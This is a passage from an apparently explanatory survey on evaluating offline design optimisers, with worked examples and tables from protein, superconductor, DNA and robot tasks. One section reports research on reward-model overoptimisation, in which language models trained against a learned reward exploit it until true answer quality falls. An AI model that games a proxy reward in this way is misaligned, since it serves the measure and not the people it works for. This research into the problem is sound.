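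The gap can be small even when individual predictions are far off, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. The root mean squared error doesn't show whether the proxy scores designs too high or too low, and a few huge errors can dominate it. The rank correlation doesn't reflect the size of the errors, and the top-pick loss is zero for a batch of equally bad designs. The gap and the error also need a baseline, which the evaluator can get from recorded designs that the proxy did not train on. An error of 36 kelvin on the proposals would be ordinary for a proxy with the same error on held-out materials, but alarming for one that is usually wrong by 7 kelvin on them.

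### What a small oracle gap guarantees

Fannjiang and Listgarten define their "oracle gap" in terms of probabilities instead of scores. Let $S$ be the design goal, such as a critical temperature above 74 kelvin. Let $P(y \in S \mid x)$ be the true probability that a measurement of design $x$ meets the goal, and let $P_\beta(y \in S \mid x)$ be the proxy's estimate of it. For designs drawn from the optimiser's search distribution $p_\theta$, the oracle gap is

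$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\,|P(y \in S \mid x) - P_\beta(y \in S \mid x)|\,\big]$$

If the oracle gap is at most $\epsilon$, the share of designs that truly meet the goal is within $\epsilon$ of the share the proxy predicts, because the size of an average difference cannot exceed the average absolute difference. Suppose the proxy assigns each of the five superconductors a probability of 1 of exceeding 74 kelvin. Only C and D do, so the oracle gap is 0.6, and the true share of 0.4 is 0.6 below the predicted share of 1.

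The guarantee covers the accuracy of the proxy's predictions about the designs, not the quality of the designs. For example, a proxy that correctly gives every proposal a zero chance of success has an oracle gap of zero. Fannjiang and Listgarten make the same point, and add that successful design requires the predicted share of successful designs to be high.

They also prove a bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proxy's predicted distribution of scores is from the true one. If the divergence averages at most $\epsilon$ over the search distribution, the oracle gap is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. The bound justifies their method of retraining the proxy on reweighted data, which aims to reduce the divergence in the region being searched.

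However, the bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. If the proxy and the truth both have normal noise with standard deviation $s$, the bound simplifies to the root mean squared error divided by $2s$. Guaranteeing an oracle gap of at most 0.1 would then require an error of at most $s/5$. In the superconductor experiment below, the noise is 1 kelvin and the smallest error is 7.4 kelvin, which gives a bound of 3.7, although the oracle gap cannot exceed 1. This is only a rough guide, because the proxies there estimate their own noise. Fannjiang and Listgarten acknowledge that it is unclear how to estimate the oracle gap in practice, and they do not estimate it in their experiments.

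### Ordinary selection error and exploitation

Ma and Zhao's selection tax makes even an unbiased proxy overrate its top pick, so an evaluator needs to know how large a gap between predicted and true scores to expect without exploitation. Suppose the true scores and the proxy's errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and K = 128. Each prediction is the sum of a true score and an error, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, and the highest of the 128 averages $2.59 \times \sqrt{2} = 3.67$. The true score and the error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average. The top pick's true score therefore averages 1.83, while best-of-K averages 2.59.

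If 1% of all designs now have an error of exactly +10, regardless of their true scores, a batch of 128 contains at least one of them with probability $1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 72\%$. Such a design almost always becomes the top pick, and its true score averages 0 because that score played no part in the choice.

| Average value | Ordinary errors only | One design with an error of +10 |
|---|---|---|
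| Top pick, predicted | 3.67 | 10 |
| Top pick, true | 1.83 | 0 |
| Best-of-K | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| Mean proxy gap over the batch | 0 | 0.08 |
| Root mean squared error | about 1.0 | about 1.3 |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | 0.68 |

If a batch contains two or more of these designs, the proxy picks the best of them, so the top pick's true score averages about 0.35 over all affected batches. Best-of-K does not change, because the faulty predictions do not alter any true score. The mean gap and the rank correlation hardly change, since 127 of the 128 designs are as before. An evaluator who averages over the whole batch could easily miss the one error that matters to a user who builds a single design, so the gap for the top pick is worth reporting separately.

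The top pick's gap of 1.83 in the ordinary case is the baseline for judging larger gaps. If the true scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the errors have standard deviation $s$, ordinary selection produces an expected gap of $c_K s^2/\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$ for the top pick, where $c_K$ is again the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. In the example, ordinary selection would usually produce a gap between about 0.3 and 3.4, so a gap of 10 is clear evidence of a problem beyond ordinary selection.

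A real optimiser also selects designs before it submits a batch, which raises the baseline. Suppose it takes the 128 highest predictions from 100,000 random candidates, still with ordinary errors only. The mean gap over the batch is then about 2.3 instead of 0, and the rank correlation within the batch falls from 0.69 to about 0.23. The proxy is as accurate as before, but its predictions for the chosen designs are so close together that random errors mostly determine the order of the true scores. A positive gap and a weak rank correlation are therefore normal in a batch of top proposals. Ma and Zhao's bound on the selection tax gives a rough upper limit: for 100,000 candidates, ordinary selection can inflate the top pick by at most 6.8 standard deviations of the error on average.

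### Misled searches in the protein experiment

Brookes and colleagues designed their protein experiment so that the proxies would have to extrapolate. They started with 50,000 variants of a green fluorescent protein and kept the 34,256 in the brighter of two clusters. A Gaussian process fitted to the measurements supplied the true scores. They then trained the proxies on 5,000 proteins chosen at random from the dimmest fifth by true score.

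They tested three proxies: a single neural network with one constant noise level, and ensembles of five and twenty networks that also estimated their own uncertainty. They checked each proxy on 1,851 dim proteins left out of training and on all 27,404 brighter ones. All three were severely biased on the brighter proteins. Averaging twenty networks did not remove the bias, probably because all twenty were trained on the same dim proteins.

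The experiment compared eight optimisers, with three runs for each proxy. Five of the optimisers draw many proteins from a generative model, so Brookes and colleagues could compare the average true scores of groups with higher and lower predictions. For three of the five, the groups fell out of order. These three make no use of the distribution of the training data:

- DbAS repeatedly refits its generator to proteins that the proxy considers likely to exceed a rising threshold.
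- Reward-weighted regression gives each protein a weight that grows exponentially with its prediction.
- CEM-PI keeps the proteins with the highest predicted probability of improving on a known score.

CbAS, the paper's own method, had the groups in the right order and the highest true scores. The comparison with DbAS is the most informative, because CbAS differs from it mainly by a factor that gives less weight to proteins that are unlikely under the training distribution. Across all five optimisers, those with a better ordering also had higher true scores.

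Brookes and colleagues also plotted the 80th percentile of the predictions and the average true score of the same samples at every iteration of each search. In a misled search, the predicted curve is high while the true curve is low. The last point on each curve represents the top pick.

The vertical distance between the curves reflects more than the proxy gap, because one curve is a percentile and the other an average. If both describe the full set of samples and the scores are normally distributed, the 80th percentile would be 0.84 standard deviations above the mean even with a perfect proxy. The directions of the curves are better evidence. The grouped scores also have a weakness, since the top group in each run is in effect a single protein and each average covers only three runs. The two checks are still useful together because they have different weaknesses, and the trajectories can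 also show when a search went wrong.

### Large errors and good designs in the superconductor experiment

Fannjiang and Listgarten give figures for both the errors and the true scores in their superconductor experiment. Their proxy, an ensemble of three neural networks, had an error of 6.95 to 7.40 kelvin on held-out materials. They ran each of six optimisers both with a fixed proxy and with one retrained on reweighted data at every iteration, and averaged the results over ten trials.

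In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the fixed proxy and the figure after it is for the retrained proxy. The median, the maximum and the share improved cover only the top fifth of materials, ranked by predicted score. The rank correlation and the error cover all 17,015 materials from the same iteration. FB is a method that changes its pool of samples gradually.

| Optimiser | Median (kelvin) | Maximum (kelvin) | Share improved | Rank correlation | Error (kelvin) |
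|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 51.5 → 76.4 | 103.8 → 119.8 | 0.11% → 3.78% | 0.05 → 0.56 | 17.2 → 12.9 |
| DbAS | 57.0 → 78.9 | 98.4 → 111.6 | 0.11% → 4.4% | 0.01 → 0.01 | 29.6 → 24.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 → 71.4 | 102.0 → 114.0 | 0.05% → 1.60% | 0.92 → 0.65 | 7.4 → 12.7 |
| FB | 49.2 → 64.2 | 100.6 → 111.6 | 0.14% → 0.86% | 0.09 → 0.49 | 17.5 → 11.1 |
| CEM-PI | 34.5 → 67.0 | 55.8 → 98.0 | 0% → 1.69% | −0.16 → 0.13 | 148.3 → 29.4 |
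| CMA-ES | 42.1 → 50.2 | 69.4 → 85.8 | 0% → 0.01% | 0.27 → 0.52 | 27,493 → 9,500 |

The clearest failure is CMA-ES with a fixed proxy. Its best material averaged 69.4 kelvin, and the proxy's error was 27,493 kelvin. The true scores are far smaller than that error, so some predictions must have been tens of thousands of kelvin from any possible temperature. Ordinary selection cannot explain this, because with an error of 7.4 kelvin, Ma and Zhao's bound limits the expected inflation of the top pick to about 55 kelvin, even for a million candidates. The average may still reflect a few extreme trials, and the root mean squared error does not show whether the predictions were too high or too low.

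The rank correlation would not have singled out this search, because it was 0.27 for CMA-ES and only 0.05 for CbAS, even though the best CbAS material scored 34 kelvin higher. Retraining left the rank correlation for DbAS at 0.01 but raised its share of improved materials from 0.11% to 4.4%, the highest in the table. The search had apparently moved the population of materials to a better region, although the proxy could not reliably rank the materials within it. The rank correlation within a batch therefore helps in deciding whether to rely on the proxy to choose among the proposals, but it is a poor measure of whether the search succeeded.

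Reward-weighted regression shows that an optimiser can propose worse materials even when its proxy's error is lower. With a fixed proxy, the error was 7.4 kelvin and the rank correlation was 0.92, but the median material reached only 43.4 kelvin. The error was almost the same as on held-out materials, which suggests that the search had stayed close to the training data. Retraining the proxy raised the median to 71.4 kelvin and the maximum from 102 to 114 kelvin, while the error grew to 12.7 kelvin. The search had moved to new materials that were better but harder to predict, so the larger error does not mean that retraining made the proxy less accurate on the same materials.

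The result also depended on the proxy's size. When Fannjiang and Listgarten repeated the experiment with a larger network, the fixed proxy's error for reward-weighted regression was 55.5 kelvin, its rank correlation was −0.24 and the best material averaged only 81.3 kelvin. Retraining cut the error to 12.7 kelvin and raised the best material's average to 114.8 kelvin. The retrained proxy gave almost the same result with both networks, but the fixed proxy was the most accurate in the table with the smaller network and highly inaccurate with the larger one. Low error with a single choice of network is therefore weak evidence that an optimiser avoids exploitation.

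### Ranking against squared error

Several researchers argue that a proxy's ranking matters more than its squared error. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* proves that if a proxy puts all designs in the right order, the design it scores highest is the true best, however wrong its scores are. The paper proposes a measure based on precision at $k$, the share of the proxy's top $k$ designs that are truly among the best $k$. For A to E, the precision at 3 is two thirds, because B and C are in both top threes. The measure is the area under the curve of precision at $k$ against $k/N$, where $N$ is the number of designs. It is about 0.5 for a random order and about 1 for a perfect one.

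To compare this measure with squared error, the researchers trained five gradient-based methods with eight random seeds each, giving 40 proxies per task. They computed both measures for each proxy on high-scoring designs that Design-Bench hides from optimisers, then correlated each measure with the best-of-128 score. In the table, a positive correlation means that proxies that did better on that measure tended to lead to better designs.

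| Task | Correlation for squared error | Correlation for precision area |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.161 | 0.257 |
| D'Kitty | 0.243 | 0.503 |
| Superconductor | −0.116 | 0.101 |
| TF Bind 8 | −0.239 | 0.520 |
| TF Bind 10 | −0.573 | −0.087 |

The ranking measure does better on every task, but even if the 40 proxies were independent, only two of its five correlations would be large enough to distinguish from zero. The proxies are not really independent, because they come from only five methods. One of the two correlations, for D'Kitty, is also uncertain because the paper's scatter plot gives it as 0.64.

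The comparison may also make squared error look worse than it is. On superconductors, the paper lists squared errors of about 8,400 and 8,200 for two of the methods and about 1 for the other three. The square root of 8,400 is 92, a typical critical temperature in kelvin for the hidden materials, so the two methods' predictions were probably in standardised units while the true scores were in kelvin. The robot tasks show the same pattern. If the correlations use these values, mismatched units account for part of the apparent weakness of squared error. The mismatch cannot affect a measure based on order.

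The precision area is a limited guide to the quality of the top proposals. It gives equal weight to every $k$, so on the 30,000 hidden sequences used for TF Bind 10, the values up to $k = 128$ make up less than 0.5% of the curve. It is also measured on hidden designs from the benchmark, not on the designs that the optimiser proposed. On Ant, plain gradient ascent had an area of 0.363, worse than random, and a best-of-128 score of 0.273. The low area is not a good explanation for the low score, because a method called Tri-Mentoring had an even lower area of 0.346 but scored 0.891.

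Training a proxy to rank tends to improve the designs, though by small amounts. When the researchers replaced squared error with a ranking loss in nine existing methods, the best-of-128 score rose in 37 of 45 combinations of method and task, stayed the same in six and fell in two. Gradient ascent on Ant improved only from 0.273 to 0.280, still far below the dataset best of 0.565. Their complete method reached 0.949 on Ant, but the same procedure with squared error reached 0.933, so most of that improvement must have come from something other than the ranking loss.

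Changes unrelated to ranking can help about as often. In *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) test another penalty on proxies that are sensitive to small changes in their weights. Adding it to 11 optimisers raised the best-of-128 score in 35 of 44 combinations and lowered it in four. The increases averaged about 0.019. Many of the gains in both papers are smaller than the variation between runs.

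Lyu and colleagues provide a more precise theory. They define the ranking error as the probability that a proxy places a near-optimal design below a worse one, and relate it to squared error. Suppose the true scores in every such pair differ by at least $\gamma$. The proxy can reverse the order only if it is wrong by at least $\gamma/2$ about one of the two designs, which leads to

$$\text{ranking error} \le \frac{4}{\gamma^2}\big(\text{MSE}_{\text{near-optimal}} + \text{MSE}_{\text{other}}\big)$$

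where MSE is the mean squared error on each group. If the scores differ by at least 20 kelvin and the proxy's root mean squared error is 3 kelvin on both groups, it misorders at most 18% of pairs. With an error of 10 kelvin the bound is 2, which rules out nothing. Low squared error is thus enough for a good ranking if it holds for the near-optimal designs as well, but it is not necessary.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking losses have better guarantees than squared error, particularly when $\gamma$ is small. However, they compare upper bounds, and a lower upper bound does not prove a lower error. When scores vary continuously, designs just above and just below the near-optimal threshold have almost equal scores, so $\gamma$ is close to zero and the bound for squared error becomes useless however accurate the proxy is. The bound for ranking includes a term for the difference between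 the training pairs and the pairs that matter, and this term may also be large.

Their experiments are more direct evidence. On the two-variable test function with three peaks, they measured the ranking error of three proxies at increasing distances from the data. The proxy trained mainly on pairs that match a design from the top fifth with a worse one had the lowest error at every distance, and lower ranking error was associated with better final designs. On Design-Bench, the new method leads the earlier ranking method by only 0.006 on TF Bind 8 and 0.001 on Ant, both within the variation between runs, and trails it by 0.008 on superconductors.

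The theory also assumes that the search finds the proxy's maximum. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a search can fail even when the proxy ranks designs correctly overall, because gradient ascent depends on the local slopes along its path. A high rank correlation on recorded designs is therefore no substitute for comparing predicted and true scores for the designs the search reached.

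## Tuning and stopping without the ground truth

Comparing predicted and true scores can show where a search went wrong, but only after the ground-truth oracle has scored the designs. In a real offline problem, the user must choose the optimiser's settings and decide when to stop it before any true scores exist, so a fair evaluation must impose the same restriction.

### The rule, and what breaking it hides

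Trabucco and colleagues write that an optimiser should not query the oracle during training, "even for hyperparameter tuning". Hyperparameters are the settings that a person chooses, such as the step size, the number of steps or the size of the network. Let $H$ be the hyperparameters, $M$ the final true score and $D$ the optimiser's dataset. Tuning is offline if

$$H \perp M \mid D$$

Under this rule, once the dataset is known, the final score gives no further information about which settings the researcher chose. A researcher follows the rule by choosing the settings with the lowest error on held-out records, but breaks it by trying a grid of settings and keeping the one with the highest true score.

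A hypothetical search shows why this matters. It starts from the best design in the dataset, which scores 0.60, and follows its proxy for 200 steps.

| Step | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 1.50 | 0.30 |

A user who sees only the predictions has no reason to stop early and ends up with a design whose true score is 0.30. A researcher who lets the oracle pick the step can report 0.75, a clear improvement on the dataset. The proxy gap for the reported design also shrinks, from 1.20 to 0.25. The search exploited its proxy just as badly in both cases, but the researcher's report leaves out the later steps, where the true score fell.

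If the researcher counts step 0 as a candidate, the reported score cannot fall below the starting score. A search that made its designs worse at every step would then get the same score as one that left them unchanged.

Repeating the run does not expose the leak. A score that is high by luck usually falls in a new run. But if the search really peaks near step 100, every new run that stops there will score about 0.75, and the result will look reproducible. Without the true scores, no one could have known to stop at step 100.

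Tuning against the oracle also inflates a method's score through luck. On superconductors, gradient ascent's normalised best-of-128 score had a standard deviation of 0.024 between runs. If a researcher ran ten equally good settings once each and kept the best, the expected gain would be $1.54 \times 0.024 = 0.037$. Gradient ascent's published lead over CbAS on this task is 0.015, so this much tuning could easily reverse the order of two methods.

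Some leaks are less deliberate. Trabucco and colleagues rescale designs and scores before gradient ascent, and report that the same method did 1.4 times worse on Hopper without rescaling. They had an independent reason to rescale, since it often helps neural networks. Still, anyone who keeps the better of two versions after such a comparison has used the oracle to choose. Making one choice for all tasks leaks much less than choosing separately for each, because a single choice cannot be adapted to each task's peculiarities.

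### What Design-Bench prescribes

Appendix F of the Design-Bench paper recommends offline checks for each type of optimiser:

- For the proxy, train until the error on held-out records stops falling. If the search retrains the proxy as it goes, check that the held-out rank correlation stays above a threshold such as 0.9.
- For a generative model, measure how well it explains held-out designs. CbAS uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses designs into a short code and reconstructs them. Its main setting, $\beta$, should be the smallest value that keeps the codes from collapsing during the search.
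- For model inversion networks, which generate a design for a requested score, check that the designs really change when the requested score does.
- For conservative objective models, make the proxy as pessimistic about unfamiliar designs as possible while it still predicts held-out records well.

These checks can detect a broken model, but a model can pass every test on held-out records and still fail on the designs the search reaches.

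Guidance is most limited on when to stop. Gradient ascent runs for 200 steps on every task and conservative objective models for 50. Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that gradient ascent is sensitive to the number of steps, call this number "more difficult to tune" than the step size, and leave an offline rule for choosing it to future work. Using a fixed number still breaks the rule against tuning on the ground truth if someone chose it by comparing true scores, and even a number chosen without them may work well on one task but fail on another.

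### Following the true score through the search

On Ant, the robot-body task, gradient ascent ended with worse bodies than the best one it started from. The final bodies alone do not show whether the search found better ones along the way. If it did, stopping earlier would have helped. If every step made the bodies worse, no stopping rule could have helped, and the proxy or the step size has to change.

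Conservative objective models did far better on the same task, but the comparison is similarly ambiguous. They train the proxy differently from plain gradient ascent and also take a quarter as many steps, so some of their lead could come from stopping earlier. True scores along both searches would help separate the two explanations.

An evaluator can collect these scores without breaking the rule by saving the designs at regular intervals and scoring them after the search is over, as long as the scores do not influence the settings or the choice of which step to report. Scoring 128 designs at each of 200 steps takes 25,600 oracle calls per run, while scoring them at ten checkpoints takes 1,280. A lookup table or a random forest can handle these calls quickly, but on the image-classifier task even ten checkpoints would require 1,280 training runs.

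Three numbers describe most of what a user would want to know about the trajectory. Let $f_t$ be the true score at checkpoint $t$, $T$ the number of checkpoints after the start, and $y_{\text{best}}$ the dataset best:

$$\text{loss since peak} = \max_{t \le T} f_t - f_T, \qquad \text{mean gain} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_t - y_{\text{best}})$$

The third is the share of checkpoints at which the true score beats the dataset best. For the imaginary search above, the loss since the peak is 0.45, the mean gain is −0.03 and the share is one half. The mean gain is the expected gain from stopping at a random checkpoint, which is roughly what a user with no reliable stopping rule does. It is negative here, even though the best checkpoint gains 0.15.

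SOO-Bench, the collection that includes the space-mission tasks, likewise argues that an optimiser should beat its dataset stably throughout the search. Stability alone is not enough, because a search that never moves has no loss since its peak. An evaluator should therefore report both the loss and the gain.

### A sudden jump in a search for regulatory DNA

*Regulatory DNA Sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) contains a real search with this kind of failure. The search designs promoters, short stretches of DNA that control how active a gene is, and scores them by the gene's activity in yeast. The optimiser is a DNA language model that generates 256 sequences of 80 letters in each round and is then adjusted to produce more sequences like those with high predicted scores.

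For an offline test, Yang and colleagues took a random half of the measured sequences, removed those above the 95th percentile and trained the proxy on the rest. A second model, trained on the complete dataset, served as the ground-truth oracle. They plotted each model's average score for the top 16 sequences in each round.

Both curves rose steadily at first. Around round 80, the proxy's predictions jumped sharply. The oracle's score also spiked briefly, then declined while the optimiser kept moving towards higher proxy predictions. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the search finding a point that really did look good and then overshooting it.

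The true score rose for most of the search, so an evaluation that stopped at round 70 would have revealed no problem. Reporting the best round would have hidden the decline, because that round was the spike. Yang and colleagues instead calculate their main results from the final round, as an offline evaluation should.

The example is a single run. The oracle is a learned model that shares training data with the proxy, so it may have missed some of the proxy's errors or added its own. The decline also does not seem typical of the final results. Over five runs on the same yeast dataset, the top 16 sequences in the last round averaged 1.06 with a standard deviation of 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the highest score in the full dataset.

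The same paper shows roughly how much access to the oracle improves results. Yang and colleagues ran several optimisers on a dataset of enhancers, another type of regulatory DNA, from a human blood cell line, both with the oracle guiding the search and with only the proxy. Their own method scored 0.92 to 0.93 with the oracle and 0.75 with the proxy. PEX, an evolutionary search, fell from about 0.95 to 0.76. The starting data also differed between the two settings, so the oracle may not account for the whole difference. The difference is still large enough that a method tuned on true scores should not be compared with one that had no access to them.

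Gradient ascent did better in these experiments than Yang and colleagues expected. On the blood-cell data, the proxy's predictions kept rising while the oracle's score for the decoded sequences rose sharply and then fell, so a good stopping rule could have kept the early improvement. When Yang and colleagues trained the proxy only on sequences below the 60th percentile, gradient ascent had the highest top score of six methods on a liver cell line and the lowest on a nerve cell line. Success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the same settings will work on another, even a closely related one.

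### Over-optimisation in language models

Researchers who train language models have measured the same rise and fall in much more detail. They often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's real preferences, which are the ground truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true quality of the answers changes as this optimisation continues.

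"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth, because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The study trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and used the other 10,000 to measure the smaller models' error.

One of their two optimisation methods is *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Unlike best-of-K, best-of-n chooses with the proxy, so the true reward of the answer it keeps is a top-pick score. The experiment therefore measures how the top-pick score changes as the batch grows.

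Gao and colleagues express the amount of optimisation as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here a measure of how far the selected answers' distribution has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

They found that the average true reward, measured relative to the original model, follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

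where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. The last column of this table uses the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Answers sampled, n | KL divergence | d | True reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

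With these values, sampling ten times would give a user a better answer than sampling 60,000 times. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

A fall in true scores as predicted scores rise is stronger evidence of exploitation than a gap between the two. Ordinary selection error can produce a large gap, but it cannot make the expected true reward fall as predictions rise if the true rewards and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues observed such a fall and concluded that either the errors had broken these assumptions or some other effect was at work. An evaluator who sees the same pattern in a design search can draw the same conclusion.

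Their other method, reinforcement learning, adjusts the language model itself and follows a slightly different curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher true rewards. Gao and colleagues also tested penalising the KL divergence, which is a common way to keep the optimised model close to the original. The penalty made the true reward level off sooner but did not improve it at any given divergence, so it acted like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on the settings.

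The curve alone does not provide a stopping rule, because estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires true scores at several distances. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one may be much too short or too long for the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model to exploit. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

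*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) comes closer to addressing the stopping problem. It treats the KL divergence as a budget and studies how large the budget should be for a proxy trained on a given number of comparisons. A rule that sets the budget from the number of comparisons would suit offline work, because that number is known before the search begins.

### Choosing settings with better designs held back

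Without true scores for the proposals, a researcher needs a substitute metric that tends to correlate with those scores. Beckham and colleagues tested five candidate metrics on tasks where true scores were available. Their optimisers were diffusion models, which generate a design for a requested score.

An ordinary validation set is a random part of the training data, so it cannot test whether a model works outside the range of scores it was trained on. Beckham and colleagues instead trained on lower-scoring designs and validated on higher-scoring ones for Ant, D'Kitty, Superconductor and a reduced version of Hopper. Design-Bench withholds no Hopper designs, so they split the 3,200 Hopper controllers at the median, training on the worse half and validating on the better half.

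Four of the five metrics use the validation model, a neural network trained on both sets.

| Metric | What it measures | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Whether the designs' predicted scores match the scores requested | 3 |
| Fréchet distance | How closely the generated designs resemble the validation designs overall, according to a hidden layer of the validation model | 2 |
| Predicted reward | Average predicted score of the 128 generated designs with the highest predictions | 1 |
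| Denoising loss | How badly the diffusion model removes noise added to validation designs, given their scores | 1 |
| Density and coverage | How many generated designs lie near validation designs, and how many validation designs have a generated one nearby | 0 |

For agreement, the model generates a design $\tilde x_i$ for each score $y_i$ in the validation set $V$. The metric is the average squared difference between that score and the validation model's prediction:

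$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V}\big(\hat f_{\text{val}}(\tilde x_i) - y_i\big)^2$$

Beckham and colleagues trained diffusion models with many different settings. For each metric, they saved the version of each model that scored best on it during training. They then averaged the true scores of that version's top 128 designs, as ranked by the validation model. A useful metric should correlate strongly with this average across settings.

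Beckham and colleagues made seven comparisons, covering all four tasks with one way of steering the diffusion model towards high scores and three tasks with another. Agreement had the strongest correlation in three of the seven. One possible reason is that it penalises overestimates. If the diffusion model is given a target score of 0.7 and the validation model predicts 1.4 for the resulting design, the design does badly on agreement but very well on predicted reward. Beckham and colleagues similarly suggest that it may be wise to rely less on the size of the predictions when the validation model has little data.

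The ranking is tentative, however. If all five metrics were equally likely to win each comparison, at least one would still win three or more of the seven about two-thirds of the time. Counting only wins also understates how well predicted reward did, since it was among the two best metrics on Ant, D'Kitty and Superconductor with the steering method used on all four tasks. Denoising loss could be used in only four of the seven comparisons, because the other steering method trains a diffusion model that never receives the scores. Its one win was on Hopper, where no metric did well and the models had only 1,600 training examples with 5,126 numbers each.

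The setting that mattered most was the *guidance weight*, which controls how strongly the diffusion model favours the requested score over variety. When the weight was too high, the model produced poor designs that were supposed to score highly, and when it was too low, the model missed the high-scoring designs. Users most need a reliable metric for this setting because the wrong value can lead directly to exploitation.

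The study covers one family of generative models and only tasks whose designs are lists of numbers. For superconductors, the ground truth is a random forest trained on both the training and validation designs. The split also relies on designs that Design-Bench withholds from optimisers.

A user without such designs could apply the same idea by holding back the best part of the dataset. With 17,010 superconductors, the user might train the optimiser on the worst 13,608, choose its settings using the other 3,402, and then retrain it on all of them before generating proposals. This follows the Design-Bench rule, but it assumes settings that work for getting from poor materials to good ones also work for getting from good ones to better ones.

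### A statistical guarantee

A validation metric can rank settings, but even the top-ranked setting may be bad. Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable algorithm selection for machine learning-guided design*, give a way to test whether a setting is good enough. The user lists candidate optimisers and settings and defines success, for example as at least 10% of designs scoring above a target. The method returns the candidates with enough evidence of success, which may be none.

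It needs $n$ measured designs that the proxies did not train on. For each candidate, the user also generates $N$ new designs and records the proxy's predictions for them. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a score $y$ is above the target and 0 otherwise. The estimated share of successful designs is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(\hat y'_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\big[g(y_j) - g(\hat y_j)\big]$$

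where $\hat y'_i$ is the prediction for a new design, and $y_j$ and $\hat y_j$ are the true and predicted scores of a measured one. The sum on the left is the share of new designs that the proxy expects to succeed. The sum on the right corrects it for the proxy's mistakes on the measured designs. The weight $w_j$ is the same ratio of design frequency to data frequency that can correct held-out error, so mistakes count most where the optimiser is searching.

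Suppose the proxy predicts that 40% of the new designs will succeed and the correction is −25 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 15%. If the standard error is 2 points, the estimate is 2.5 standard errors above the required 10%. The candidate's p-value is then about 0.006, the probability of an estimate at least this high from a candidate whose true success rate is exactly 10%.

On a longer menu, at least one bad candidate is more likely to look good by chance. Fannjiang and Park therefore select a candidate only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will accept and $m$ is the number of candidates. With $\alpha = 0.10$, the candidate in the example would meet the limit for a menu of ten (0.01) but not for a menu of twenty (0.005).

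With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every selected candidate meets the success criterion. This guarantee holds exactly for a slower version of the p-value and approximately, with enough data, for the version above. It applies to the average share of a candidate's designs that succeed, so any particular design may still fail.

The method also guards against searches that go too far from the data. As the optimiser moves away from the measured designs, a few weights become very large and the estimate becomes more uncertain. The candidate then fails the test even if its designs are good, because the data cannot show that they are.

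Fannjiang and Park tested the method on the design of a small protein, GB1, with four positions to vary and menus of a few hundred candidates. When they knew the exact weights, the method selected an unsuccessful candidate less often than the chosen error rate allowed. They also adapted conformal prediction, an existing technique with a similar guarantee, but it was so conservative that it never selected anything. *Forecasting labels under distribution-shift for machine-guided sequence design* (Wheelock, Malina and colleagues, 2022) instead forecasts the distribution of scores in a large set of designed sequences before anyone makes them. Fannjiang and Park report that their method chose successful candidates more effectively than this approach, even when they had to estimate the weights.

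The exact weights are hard to know. In the GB1 experiment, each position had its own list of probabilities for the amino acids, so the probability of any protein was just the product of its amino acids' probabilities. Fannjiang and Listgarten note in their 2023 paper that many real datasets have no such formula, such as those that combine natural proteins with earlier designs and results from the literature. Most optimisers have no formula for their proposals either. A user can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish proposals from recorded designs, and can generate as many proposals as the classifier needs, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

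In principle, one could also use the method to choose when to stop. A menu might contain the same gradient-ascent search stopped after 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps, and with $\alpha = 0.10$ each version would need a p-value of 0.025 or less. The weights would have to be estimated, because gradient ascent has no formula for the probability of its end points.

Like other forms of reweighting, the method also cannot correct the proxy in regions without records. A laboratory could collect those records by measuring a random sample of designs from the new region, but the problem would then no longer be strictly offline.

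## Combining scores across runs and tasks

A results table for design optimisers usually has a row for each optimiser and a column for each task. In Design-Bench, each cell gives the mean and standard deviation of the normalised best-of-128 score over eight runs, which summarises 1,024 true scores. The evaluator can then average each optimiser's scores or ranks across tasks to get a single figure.

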